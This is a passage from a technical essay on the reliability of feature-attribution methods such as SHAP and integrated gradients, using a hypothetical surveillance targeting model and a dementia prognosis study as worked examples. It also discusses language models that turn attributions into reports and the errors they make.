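To find out how common reversals are, the researchers trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. They called a dataset unstable if any two features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this test, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

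They consider 68% a lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate is just above 10%. But the test can also count pairs whose true rate is below 10%. A pair that truly reverses in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. In a dataset with 30 independent pairs like this, the chance that at least one crosses it is about 90%. This probably explains part of the difference between small and large datasets. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but it gives little information about how many of a dataset's features they affect.

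The clearest case comes from a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 tissue samples. Two of the measurements, the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 models, their order of importance reversed at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of the variation came from giving each model its own test samples. When every model had the same test samples, the number of unstable feature pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

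Correlation alone does not cause reversals. Another pair in the same data had a correlation of 0.82 but a reversal rate of only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. The researchers also found three correlated pairs in Lending Club data, but no instability. It is unclear how large the difference in importance must be to prevent reversals. At a correlation of 0.9, reversals stopped in one of their simulations once the true effects differed by 0.2, but continued in another until the difference reached 1.0.

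For the rankings to change, retraining also has to involve some randomness. When the researchers turned off the software's random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 models gave identical rankings. Turning it off does not remove the problem, because new data also introduce variation. When the researchers kept the seed fixed and gave each model a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when only the software's sampling varied.

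Instability increased as positive cases became rarer. In a simulation with 20 pairs of correlated features, 7 pairs were unstable when positive and negative cases were equally common, 19 when negatives were three times as common, and all 20 when they were five times as common. SKYNET's developers had about 100,000 ordinary phones for six couriers. They used a random forest rather than boosting, so the simulation's figures do not apply directly. But the explanation given for those figures, that a few positive cases do little to rule out competing models, still applies.

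### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy is to give up completeness. An agency would train about 25 models with different seeds, compute SHAP values for each, average them, and report a tie when the averages are too close to separate. For two features, the researchers divide the average difference in credit by its standard error,

$$Z=\frac{|\bar\varphi_j-\bar\varphi_k|}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt{M}},$$

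where $M$ is the number of models and $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation of the difference from one model to the next. If $Z$ is below 1.96, they treat the features as tied.

In the running example, suppose the training procedure picks one source at random each time, and 9 of the 25 models use only intercepts, 8 use only movement and 8 use only contacts. The man's average shares are then 1.08, 0.96 and 0.96. For intercepts and movement, $Z$ is about 0.24, so the display would show a three-way tie at about 1 each.

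Averaging works well in many tests. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues raised agreement between repeated runs from 0.376 to 0.925, where 1 is perfect. Their full procedure trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the inaccurate ones and selects up to 30 that rely on different features. Retraining with only new seeds did almost as well, at about 0.86, and equally well on simulated data. They also measured accuracy against an equal division of credit within each correlated group, which they acknowledge is a target they chose rather than a known truth.

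Averaging over 25 models does not always give a stable ranking. In the breast cancer data, perimeter and area still switched order at a rate of 29.8%. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that the rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so they had only one such average and nothing to compare it with. Their formula suggests that this pair needs about 120. With enough models, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant and a tie becomes a ranking, so whether a reviewer sees a tie depends partly on how many models the agency trains.

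New seeds also leave the training records unchanged, so every retrained model can pick up the same chance resemblances among six couriers. Averaging the models' attributions will then make the resulting credit look reliable. Leaving out a different courier each time would test for this, though with only six, the models might change a great deal.

The more basic problem is that the averaged shares may not describe the model in use. The researchers stress that their method does not change the deployed model. If that model is A, the reviewer sees a three-way tie even though the score depends entirely on intercepts, so the averaged shares can mislead her in the same way conditional SHAP can.

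Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a display that credited each source with a third of every score would never change. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of how consistent explanations are across retraining, duplicated features and other small changes, to complement checks of faithfulness.

An agency could avoid the mismatch by deploying the average of the models as well as explaining it. The average of $3I$, $3M$ and $3C$ is model D. Its marginal shares for the man are 1, 1 and 1, so the tie would then be true of the model that produced his score.

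### Reporting only what the good models agree on

Laberge and colleagues think that averaging still leads to overstated conclusions. They trained five neural networks, all with small errors, on simulated data in which two correlated inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, played identical roles. The averaged model gave $x_2$ a share of 4.65 and $x_1$ a share of 3.90, although neither was more important. Four of the five networks ranked $x_2$ first, but the one that didn't was the second most accurate.

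Their alternative is to report a statement only if it holds for every model in the Rashomon set. Here the explanation would rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ above a third input, $x_3$, but leave the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ open. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. Any order it contains also appears in the averaged ranking, provided the set includes all the models that went into the average, so the method can only remove claims from that ranking.

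For linear models, the calculation is exact. Suppose model D fits best, and the agency accepts every linear model whose mean squared error exceeds D's by at most 1% of the variance in D's scores. The man's total score can then range from 2.7 to 3.3, and the share of any one source can range from about 0.25 to 1.75. Each source raises his score in every acceptable model, but which source raises it most depends on the model. If the limit is 2%, the lower end of each share falls just below zero, so each source lowers his score in some acceptable models.

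The choice of limit therefore matters, and the data don't determine it. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting how many statements remain as the limit rises and choosing a value where a slight increase would change little.

They also applied the method to two people arrested in Florida, using models they had fitted to scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. COMPAS had given a score of 6 out of 10 to a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, and a score of 3 to a 54-year-old white man with three. When the researchers used integrated gradients with the older man as the baseline, their best-fitting model attributed part of the difference to race. Among models with a loss at most 2% higher, some gave race a negative share, but all gave age a positive share that was larger than any other feature's. The researchers caution that their models used seven features while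 COMPAS uses 137, so these results do not establish how COMPAS itself works.

For a targeting display, *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests simpler wording that gives the total for a correlated group and states that the order within it is unreliable. This works well if the group consists of, say, eight movement columns, since the reviewer still learns how much movement contributed. But if the group includes several sources, the display would attribute 3 points to "intercepts, movement and contacts" without showing how much each contributed, which is what the reviewer wanted to know.

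### One man instead of a population

Most of these experiments rank features by their average importance over many people, but a reviewer sees one man's shares. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that rankings for single cases are, on average, at least as unstable, because averaging over people smooths out some of the variation between models.

Assuming independence, the argument holds for the variation in the shares, but not necessarily for their order. It relies on the gap between two features being the same for each person as for the population. If intercepts clearly matter more for half the people and movement clearly matters more for the other half, the population averages would be almost equal. Their order could then change with every seed while each person's order stayed the same.

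In experiments, the most important feature in a single case still often changes from one model to another. The researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. They also trained 50 models to classify real newsgroup posts, which resemble intercepted text more than loan applications do. The most important word was unstable in 60% of the posts, although the models' word rankings agreed closely overall.

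Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated the effect of retraining from that of random sampling, which such results can mix up. SHAP software often estimates shares from a random sample of background rows, so it can give different answers for the same model and the same person. In one example, two runs on a single refused applicant had no overlap in their top three features. Across four datasets and several types of model, including random forests, retraining generally mattered more on the smaller datasets (392 and 988 people), and sampling mattered more on those with about 45,000. Both kinds of disagreement can occur when the model is very confident, so a high score does not make its explanation more dependable.

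An agency can largely eliminate the sampling noise by using a larger background sample or, for tree ensembles, an exact calculation, but neither removes the disagreement between models.

### An explanation can be right about the deployed model

One could argue that none of this matters to a reviewer, because the agency uses only one model. If that model is A, then 3, 0 and 0 correctly describes how it computed the man's score, and it will be the same tomorrow, even though B exists. *The Attribution Impossibility* accepts this, and distinguishes explaining what one model learned from explaining what models of that kind tend to learn.

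The reply is sound for questions about the model, such as which source a reviewer should have rechecked. It also weakens one of the researchers' conclusions, that auditing a single model for reliance on a stand-in for a protected trait amounts to a coin toss. The model may have come to rely on the stand-in by chance, but an auditor who examines the deployed model can still find out whether it does.

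The reply leaves open how much the evidence supports the score. The reviewer cannot tell from shares of 3, 0 and 0 that a model based on movement would have fitted the records equally well, or what score it would have given this man. The choice of model makes no difference for him, since A, B and D all give him 3. But the second man from the earlier example, whose movement and contacts are average, scores 3 under A, 0 under B and 1 under D, so how suspicious he looks depends on which model the agency happened to train.

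Showing each man's scores from the 25 retrained models would reveal the difference, and would take little extra work once the agency had trained them. The first man's scores would cluster around 3, while the second man's would be spread out. Even if the scores agreed closely, all the models could share an error. They learn from the same labels and phone records, so a journalist who travels like a courier could score highly in every one.

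## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

Retraining shows whether another model would have had a different explanation, but not whether the explanation is right about the model in use. Anyone can check an explanation of model A, B or D against the model's formula, but this isn't possible for a forest of several hundred trees. Sarpong and Commey point out that there is also no true attribution to compare the explanation with. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by changing the input or the model and checking whether the result fits the explanation.

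### Four common tests

A small model is enough to show how the tests work:

$$f(I,M,C)=3\max(I,M)+0.5\,C.$$

The man has $I=M=C=1$ and scores 3.5. His intercepts and movements are duplicates, since either alone is enough for 3 of the points. The tester removes a source by resetting it to the average, 0.

- *Deletion*: remove the top-ranked feature and record the score, then remove the next one as well, and so on until none is left. If the ranking is right, the score should fall early, so a low average is good.
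- *Insertion*: start with every feature removed and restore them in order of rank. The score should rise early, so a high average is good.
- *Correlation*: remove random groups of features of a fixed size. For each group, record the fall in the score and the sum of the group's attributions. The two should rise and fall together.
- *Randomisation*: replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and compute the attributions again. If they hardly change, they cannot have depended on what the model learned.

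In Sarpong and Commey's overview, two older methods for images, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet, fail the randomisation test, while plain gradients pass. The test is a useful minimum, but it doesn't show how to divide credit between duplicate inputs, because shares of 1.5 and 1.5 would change if somebody scrambled the model, and so would shares of 3 and 0.

### Two duplicate sources

The other three tests do distinguish between explanations of the man's score, but their results differ on which is best. The table compares Shapley values, integrated gradients (with the tie between the duplicates going to intercepts) and the simplest method, which credits each source with the fall in the score when that source alone is removed.

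| | Shapley values | Integrated gradients | Removing one source at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts, movement, contacts | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 3, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 1.33 | 2.17 | 2.00 |
| Insertion (high is good) | 3.17 | 3.33 | 2.50 |
| Correlation, single sources | −1 | −0.36 | 1 |
| Correlation, pairs of sources | 1 | 0.36 | −1 |

Removing either duplicate alone leaves the score unchanged, so the simplest method, which removes one source at a time, credits only contacts, which supply a seventh of the score. The correlation test rates this explanation as perfect and the Shapley values as the worst possible when it removes single sources, but the ratings reverse when it removes pairs. The insertion test favours integrated gradients because restoring the second duplicate adds nothing to the score, so a ranking does better if it places that duplicate last.

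Deletion gives the most sensible result here, but only because it continues until it has removed both duplicates. A test that stopped after one source would rate a ranking that started with contacts as the best. This problem is worse in real systems: if eight movement columns carry much the same information and a test deletes the top five, the other three can keep the score high.

Deletion can also mislead when the model adds its sources together. Under model D, replacing the man's intercepts with the average lowered his score from 3 to 2, but replacing them with the value predicted from his other sources lowered it only to 2.95. The second replacement avoids unrealistic records, but it also puts back most of what the test was meant to remove.

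A deletion curve doesn't reveal whether the remaining correlated variables have compensated for the deleted ones. *MCIR* plots such curves for its own method and several others, and notes that this compensation may occur but that the curves alone cannot show whether it explains the differences between them.

*TempShap* (2026), a paper on explaining forecasts, reports a more informative test. It simulated two equally noisy copies of the signal that drives the outcome, along with six features of pure noise. It then measured how much performance the model lost when both copies were removed together, and compared that loss with the credit each method gave the pair. When the copies were highly correlated, the paper's own method credited the pair with roughly the whole loss. In deletion tests on real data, the methods differed on weather data with redundant measurements but nearly tied on a dataset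 with one dominant feature. A good result on data without redundancy is therefore little evidence about how a method handles overlapping sources.

### The value that replaces a deleted feature

Even without duplicates, the replacement value can determine which attribution method scores best. Suppose the model computes a man's score as $I+2M$, where $I$ measures intercepts and $M$ measures movement, and he has $I=3$ and $M=1$. Resetting his intercepts to 0 removes 3 points and resetting his movement removes 2, so the best ranking puts intercepts first. If the tester instead adds the same amount of noise to each source, the noise in movement changes the score twice as much as the noise in intercepts, so the best ranking puts movement first.

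Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this for linear models. Integrated gradients is among the methods that do best at deletion when the replacement is zeros, while plain gradients do best when it is random noise. The researchers also tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs, and found that their ranking depended heavily on the replacement.

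Insertion gave much more stable rankings, but it did so by rewarding methods that quickly got the classifier back to familiar images. The test starts from a blank image, and 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike any the classifier had been trained on. None of the usual ways of replacing part of an image both removed the information and kept the image realistic. Phone records are very different from images, but a tester working with them again has to solve the problem that "no intercept" caused for integrated gradients.

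### Tests that measure different things

Shanklin and colleagues compare eight criteria for faithfulness. They also built an example in which a different explanation scores best on each of three criteria. Its model has four yes-or-no features and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The first criterion, infidelity, is the average squared difference between these drops and the attributions. The other two, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, described earlier, use only the two features with the largest attributions.

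| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of deleting any single feature. But keeping only its top two features lowers the score from 20 to 1, because those two contribute little without the others. The researchers constructed the example to prove that such conflicts are possible, so it doesn't show how often they occur.

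Shanklin and colleagues argue that finding the most accurate test will not settle these conflicts, because the same explanation can be read as making different claims. "Intercepts and movement" could mean that the score depends on those sources, or that they would be enough to produce it. The choice between these readings has to be based on how the explanation will be used.

In one example, a bank refuses a loan. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. If the bank had recorded the credit use wrongly, correcting it would lower the score by 4, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Shapley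 values could similarly misdirect a targeting reviewer who has time to recheck only one source.

### A reliability score with added duplicates

The index that Sengupta and colleagues proposed in February 2026 includes duplicate features in the test itself. They add a feature that increasingly copies an existing one, merge the two, and measure how far the explanation moves, which they call drift $\Delta$. The index is

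$$\frac{1}{1+\Delta},$$

so an explanation that does not move gets 1. They ran the test with ten random seeds and 500 samples on three sets of measurements:

| Drift from redundancy | Brain recordings | Human activity | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random attributions | 7.09 | 31.79 | 5.65 |

SHAP and integrated gradients therefore score between 0.50 and 0.57. These scores look poor partly because the researchers, when merging the explanations, discard the duplicate's share instead of adding it to the original's. If a method gives two copies of a column 1.5 points each, and the merged column 3, the index counts a change even though the source's total is the same. In a separate test with a duplicated sensor, SHAP gave the original 0.33 and the copy 0.31. That split would hardly mislead a reviewer who saw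 one total for each source.

The researchers' own method has zero drift by construction, and one of the drift values they report for SHAP under model updates is negative, which their definition rules out. An explanation that never changes also gets a perfect score, but it was useless when they used it to choose features for a prediction. Features chosen by a gradient method with a much lower stability score over time explained 87% of the variance.

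### Agreement between methods

Explanation methods often disagree, so a reviewer without a single decisive test cannot count on agreement among several methods instead. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that they match the model, because methods that use the same baseline or remove features in the same way can make the same errors. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied attribution to features inside a neural network, where researchers can alter each feature directly and measure the effect. In one part of the network, integrated gradients, SHAP and a third method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but all three matched the measured effects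 poorly.

The same study compared pairs of texts that differed in sentiment. Attribution identified the features behind added sentiment fairly well, scoring 0.79 where chance is 0.5. For removed sentiment it scored near chance, at 0.52 and 0.51, although the network detected the removal in 77% of pairs. The researchers suggest that removing a signal changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out. The loss of one of several overlapping intelligence sources might be similarly hard to trace.

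### What one attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2022) proves a more basic limit that better tests would not remove. In the worst case, someone who sees only the attributions can do no better than guess how the model behaves near the input. The theorem applies to methods that are complete, meaning the attributions add up to the difference between the score and a reference score, and linear, meaning that adding two models together adds their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

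Two models with a single source show why:

$$f_1(I)=3I,\qquad f_2(I)=\begin{cases}5I & \text{if } I\le 0.8,\\ 8-5I & \text{if } I>0.8.\end{cases}$$

Both models give the man a score of 3 when $I=1$ and 0 at the baseline, so any complete method must attribute 3 points to his intercepts in both cases. But if an analyst then finds that the true intercept value is 0.9, the first model's score falls to 2.7, while the second's rises to 3.5. The same problem arises with several sources. If we add the same movement term to both models, a method that is also linear still attributes 3 points to the intercepts in each.

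Suppose someone who sees a share of 3 says "more intercepts would raise the score" with probability $p$ and otherwise says the opposite. They are right about the first model with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1-p$. These two probabilities always add up to 1, so the person does as well as a coin toss on average across the two models.

The theorem concerns what a reader can infer from the results of methods that meet two requirements, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Sarpong and Commey describe it differently, as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

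The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. A worst-case proof doesn't establish that trained models usually behave like $f_2$. If developers constrain a model so that its score never falls when a source's value rises, $f_2$ is impossible, although the size of the response could still vary. For example, the score might reach 3 at $I=0.5$ and stay there. The attribution is also exactly right for some questions. If the intercepts proved worthless and the reviewer reset them to 0, both models' scores would fall by 3 points, matching the attribution. But when sources duplicate each other, the attribution is wrong even for this question, as the model with the maximum shows.

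Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question first and then testing it directly on the model. For the overstated intercepts, this means entering 0.9 and reading the new score. Questions that cover many combinations of inputs need more runs, but that should be manageable for a model that scores one row of phone data in a fraction of a second. The reviewer still has to decide what values to give the other sources, for example whether movement should stay at 1 when the intercepts are lower.

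### Irrelevant features with the highest scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, raise a different objection, that SHAP can give the largest share to an irrelevant feature. They call a set of features a sufficient reason if fixing their values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. The reason is minimal if no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one minimal reason, and irrelevant otherwise.

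One of their examples has four yes-or-no features. The output is 1 if feature 4 is present along with exactly two of the first three, and 0 otherwise. When all four are present, the output is 0, and the only minimal reason is that features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, since feature 4 then makes no difference. But the SHAP values are −0.12 for each of the first three features and 0.17 for feature 4, so the irrelevant feature has the largest SHAP value in magnitude.

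The figure of 0.17 is calculated correctly. If every combination of inputs is equally likely, as the researchers assume, the average output is 0.19. Learning only that feature 4 is present raises that average to 0.375, and SHAP includes this rise in the feature's average contribution. SHAP therefore measures how the expected output changes as features become known, whereas the logical definition concerns what guarantees the final result.

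Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up. They do not show how often trained models resemble these functions, and a model that reacts to two warning signs but ignores three would be odd. The examples also assume independent features, so overlap between sources does not cause the problem in them.

The same two researchers, with a co-author, later narrowed their criticism. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes the flaws entirely to the value function and defends the Shapley formula itself. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same position and uses a value function based on whether the known features guarantee the output. In the example above, a group would be worth 1 if it contained features 1, 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Those three features would then each score one third, and feature 4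 would score zero.

This fixes the example but does not help with duplicates. Two sources still get half the credit each, whether either one is enough to have a man flagged or both are needed. The difference matters to a reviewer who doubts the intercepts, because without them the man would still be flagged in the first case but not in the second.

A comparison by Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, is more reassuring about SHAP. They explained security alerts from a boosted tree model on three datasets of mobile-network traffic, with up to 478 features, using SHAP and a logical method that finds minimal sets of features sufficient for the model's output. The two methods selected substantially different sets of features, but the logical method missed none of the features that SHAP ranked highest. Its explanations were also shorter and more consistent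 across alerts of the same type. The network data is closer to SKYNET's phone records than most test data is, but its labels are far more reliable than SKYNET's, which came from a handful of suspected couriers.

### What a test needs when sources overlap

An agency could test a method on overlapping sources by scoring its own records with formulas it had written itself. Models A, B and D and the model with the maximum would be suitable. The records would keep their real correlations, and the testers would know exactly how each formula used each source. They could then check whether the method distinguished a formula that uses one source from one that uses three.

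The test would have to remove sources together as well as one at a time. For the man who scores 3.5, removing either intercepts or movement alone leaves the score at 3.5, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. Only the joint removal shows that the model was using them. The testers should replace the removed values with averages in one run and with predictions from the remaining sources in another, because a large gap between the results would be a sign of overlap. They should also add up the credit given to each source's columns before comparing methods, so that splitting credit between two copies of a column does not count as an error.

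The comparison should also include deliberately bad explanations, such as random shares and a fixed third for every source. If either scores well on a test, SHAP's score on that test means little. Success on simple formulas would still be indirect evidence about a forest trained on six couriers, so the agency would also need to remove the same groups of sources from the deployed model and compare the results with the explanation. These tests don't measure whether a reviewer who sees the explanation makes better decisions; that requires experiments on people.

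## A dementia model that credited tests never performed

An agency will have no intercepts for many people, and its software must handle the missing data somehow before the model can produce a score. An attribution method may then credit whatever the software puts in their place. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) measured how much credit is misassigned in this way in a medical model with six sources, some of which overlap.

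The study used data on 307 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running research project. All of them had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. Within three years, 91 of them developed Alzheimer's dementia, and the study trained a small neural network to predict which ones. The network's sources were demographic details, cognitive test scores, an MRI scan, a PET scan that shows the protein amyloid in the brain, spinal fluid tests, and a gene test. The PET scan and the spinal fluid tests both measure amyloid, so the information they provide partly overlaps.

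All 307 people had complete results. Kamalov left the demographic details and cognitive scores in place, hid the other four tests in all 15 possible combinations, and computed a Shapley value for each source. Restoring each hidden test then showed how much its result would have changed the prediction. This is ground truth only about the network. A restored scan can raise a patient's predicted risk without the patient actually being at higher risk.

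### How an absent source gets credit

Kamalov calls credit for a test that nobody performed phantom attribution, and measures it as a share of all credit, ignoring signs:

$$\text{phantom share}=\frac{\sum_{k\in U}|\phi_k|}{\sum_{k}|\phi_k|}.$$

Here $U$ is the set of absent sources, and the denominator sums over all sources. Absent sources get credit because the Shapley calculation compares whatever replaces the missing data with real values from other people.

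Suppose model D ($I+M+C$) scores a man whose movement and contacts are both 1 and who has no intercepts. The table shows his marginal SHAP values under three ways of handling the missing value. In the last row, the model receives no number for intercepts. Its developers trained it on records with intercepts deleted at random, so it learned to predict as well as possible from the other inputs.

| Missing intercepts | Score | Intercepts | Movement | Contacts | Phantom share |
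|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Best guess from movement and contacts, 0.95 | 2.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 32% |
| No value, model trained for gaps | 2.95 | 0.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 16% |

A reviewer who saw the shares in the second row would think three sources agreed, when there are only two. The problem is worse with Model A ($3I$), which scores the man 2.84 when the best guess is filled in. The whole score is attributed to the absent intercepts, although the guess came entirely from his movement and contacts.

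*Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a missing value filled in with the average gets zero credit in a linear model with one input. The guarantee does not extend to other models. Suppose the score is $3\max(I,M)$, the two sources are independent, and the man has a movement value of 1 and a filled-in intercept value of 0. Movement gets 1.68 and the absent intercepts get −0.37, a phantom share of 18%. The missing source counts in the man's favour because real intercepts vary, which raises the maximum on average, and a constant 0 does not.

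### Five ways of handling a missing test

The study compared five methods. The AUC column shows the chance that the network ranks a random person who develops dementia above a random person who doesn't. This was 0.91 to 0.92 with all tests present.

| Method | What the network receives | AUC with tests hidden | Phantom share, compared with an average patient | Phantom share, compared with a sample of patients |
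|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | The average result | 0.881 | 0% | 18% |
| Multiple imputation | Twenty guesses based on the other tests, with the outputs averaged | 0.892 | 21% | 23% |
| Indicator | The average and a flag for "missing" | 0.897 | 12% | 12% |
| Placeholder | A stand-in learned during training | 0.893 | 20% | 14% |
| Dropout | Nothing | 0.895 | 19% | 13% |

The zero for mean imputation is an artefact, because the filled-in value and the comparison value are both the average and exchanging them changes nothing. As with the baseline in integrated gradients, readers need to know the comparison to interpret a phantom share. Kamalov recommends comparing against the sample of patients, and on that comparison every method gave absent tests between 12% and 23% of the credit. Kamalov had expected the placeholder and dropout methods to give them little or none.

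The methods predicted about equally well, so developers who compared only accuracy would not have noticed the difference. The phantom share grew with the number of missing tests, from 5% to 10% with one missing to 28% to 45% with all four missing. When only one test was missing, the PET scan received the most credit (7% to 21%) and the gene test the least (2% to 3%). Restoring the PET scan changed the predicted probability by at least 0.10 in 26% to 43% of cases, compared with 3% to 10% for the gene test. Missing tests therefore received credit roughly in line with how much they matter when present.

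Labeling replacement data helps, but only partly. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CERD*, built a different network on data from the same project. It generates a substitute for each missing source and labels every source as observed or generated. When they hid the genetic data of people with complete records, the contribution credited to genetic data fell from 27.5% to 16.8%. It could hardly have reached zero, because one component of the network reads all the sources and the method divides that component's contribution equally among them.

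### Overlap between tests or the effect of filling in

The study did not separate the effect of correlation between tests from the effect of filling in values, or vary how strongly the tests were correlated. A phantom share alone can't show which effect produced it, because in the worked examples either one can. Model D's 16% comes entirely from correlation and would be zero if the sources were independent, while the 18% for the maximum comes entirely from filling in values, since the sources there are independent.

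Kamalov acknowledges that some of the credit may go to invented values and some to a test's absence, which can be informative if, say, sicker patients decline a lumbar puncture. The second explanation seems weak for the placeholder and dropout networks. They learned from complete records in which the software had hidden tests at random, so a missing test carried no information about the patient. They more likely inferred the missing result from the remaining tests, as model D does in the last row of its table.

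Missing values can also receive credit when they carry no information. Vo and colleagues deleted values at random from California housing data and trained XGBoost, a boosting program that accepts missing entries. With 40% of the values deleted, some missing income entries had SHAP values of about 1.6, among the model's strong effects.

*Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that filling in missing values does harm even when features are uncorrelated. Its simulation used ten independent features and three sites that each lacked two of them. In the linear model, the squared bias in the features' average importance was 0.111 with the gaps filled in and 0.027 with the true values. The sites also differed in their distributions, which probably explains the 0.027. The simulation measured importance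 across a whole population, so it doesn't show how much phantom credit one person would get. Repeating the masking study on simulated patients, with the correlation gradually raised from zero, would answer that question.

### Language models that turn attributions into prose

Some medical systems pass the attributions to a language model, which writes a short report for the doctor. Kamalov tested four language models in this role: three small Qwen2.5 models, whose weights anyone can download, and Anthropic's much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. They wrote 51,200 reports on only 40 patients, because each patient appeared under every combination of hidden tests, method of filling in the missing results, and instructions.

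The simplest instructions supplied the attributions and a list of the tests present, without mentioning that others were missing. The second set named the missing tests. The third required the narrator to fill in a template with a field for missing tests. The fourth added automatic checks and allowed the narrator to revise failed claims up to three times. Each cell gives the pooled Qwen result, then Sonnet's.

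| Instructions | Absent tests acknowledged | Claims that cite an absent test as evidence | Correct about whether a missing test would change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions only | 48%, 90% | 2.1%, 1.0% | 39%, 17% |
| Absent tests named | 88%, 88% | 0.09%, 0.01% | 27%, 6% |
| Template | 85%, 95% | 0.16%, 0.14% | 41%, 82% |
| Template and checks | 84%, 95% | 0.23%, 0% | 69%, 99.9% |

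Naming the absent tests largely stopped the narrators from citing them. The 2.1% in the first row understates the problem because it is a percentage of claims, and each report contains many claims. A language model acting as judge found phantom evidence in 17.5% of the Qwen reports it sampled from that row. One Qwen report treated four missing tests as reassuring negative results.

The last column matters most to anyone deciding what to collect next. The study counted a missing test as changing the prediction if restoring it moved the probability by at least 0.10, which happened in about 26% of the cases on which the Qwen models commented and 17% of Sonnet's. Always answering that no missing test would change the prediction would therefore have been right in about 74% of the Qwen cases and 83% of Sonnet's. Only Sonnet with checks clearly did better, although the fixed answer would never identify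 a test worth ordering.

The narrators erred in opposite directions. In 71% of the Qwen models' claims, a missing test would change the prediction, while in 76% of Sonnet's claims it would not. Some reports described a PET scan as unlikely to matter because its contribution was small, but that contribution belonged to the input that replaced the missing scan. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) had earlier restored missing inputs to ten models that combine images and text, and compared how much the answers changed with the models' own predictions of that change. The models underestimated the change in 78 of 80 settings. On a film-genre task, a median of 70% of answers changed, against a predicted 10%.

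An attribution table does not show how the network would respond to a result it has not seen. The checks supplied this by restoring the test and returning any wrong claim with the reason it was wrong. Sonnet's 99.9% shows that it corrected its claims when told they were wrong, which is useful, but not that it could judge a test's value on its own.

The automatic checker also missed some kinds of error. An AI model annotated 50 of the Qwen reports, and a memory-clinic physician confirmed the annotations. In 27 of the 50 reports, at least one claim reversed the direction of an effect or misstated a fact about the patient, and the checker flagged none of these errors. Sonnet made almost no direction errors in the reports the judge sampled.

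Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found a similar spread among five other language models that used SHAP values to explain unfavourable predictions about loans, jobs and education. The models got the direction of a feature's effect right between 71% and 99% of the time. In 86% of the errors, they presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. When all three leading features pointed towards a student passing, two of the models invented risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". A language model asked to explain a high targeting score could likewise present a fact in a man's favour as grounds for suspicion.

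Phantom credit in the network also made phantom evidence in the prose more likely. The study reports that each unit of phantom share doubled the odds, but one unit is the whole range from 0% to 100%, so going from 12% to 23% would raise the odds by only about 8%. Each additional absent test more than doubled the odds.

### A man with no intercepts

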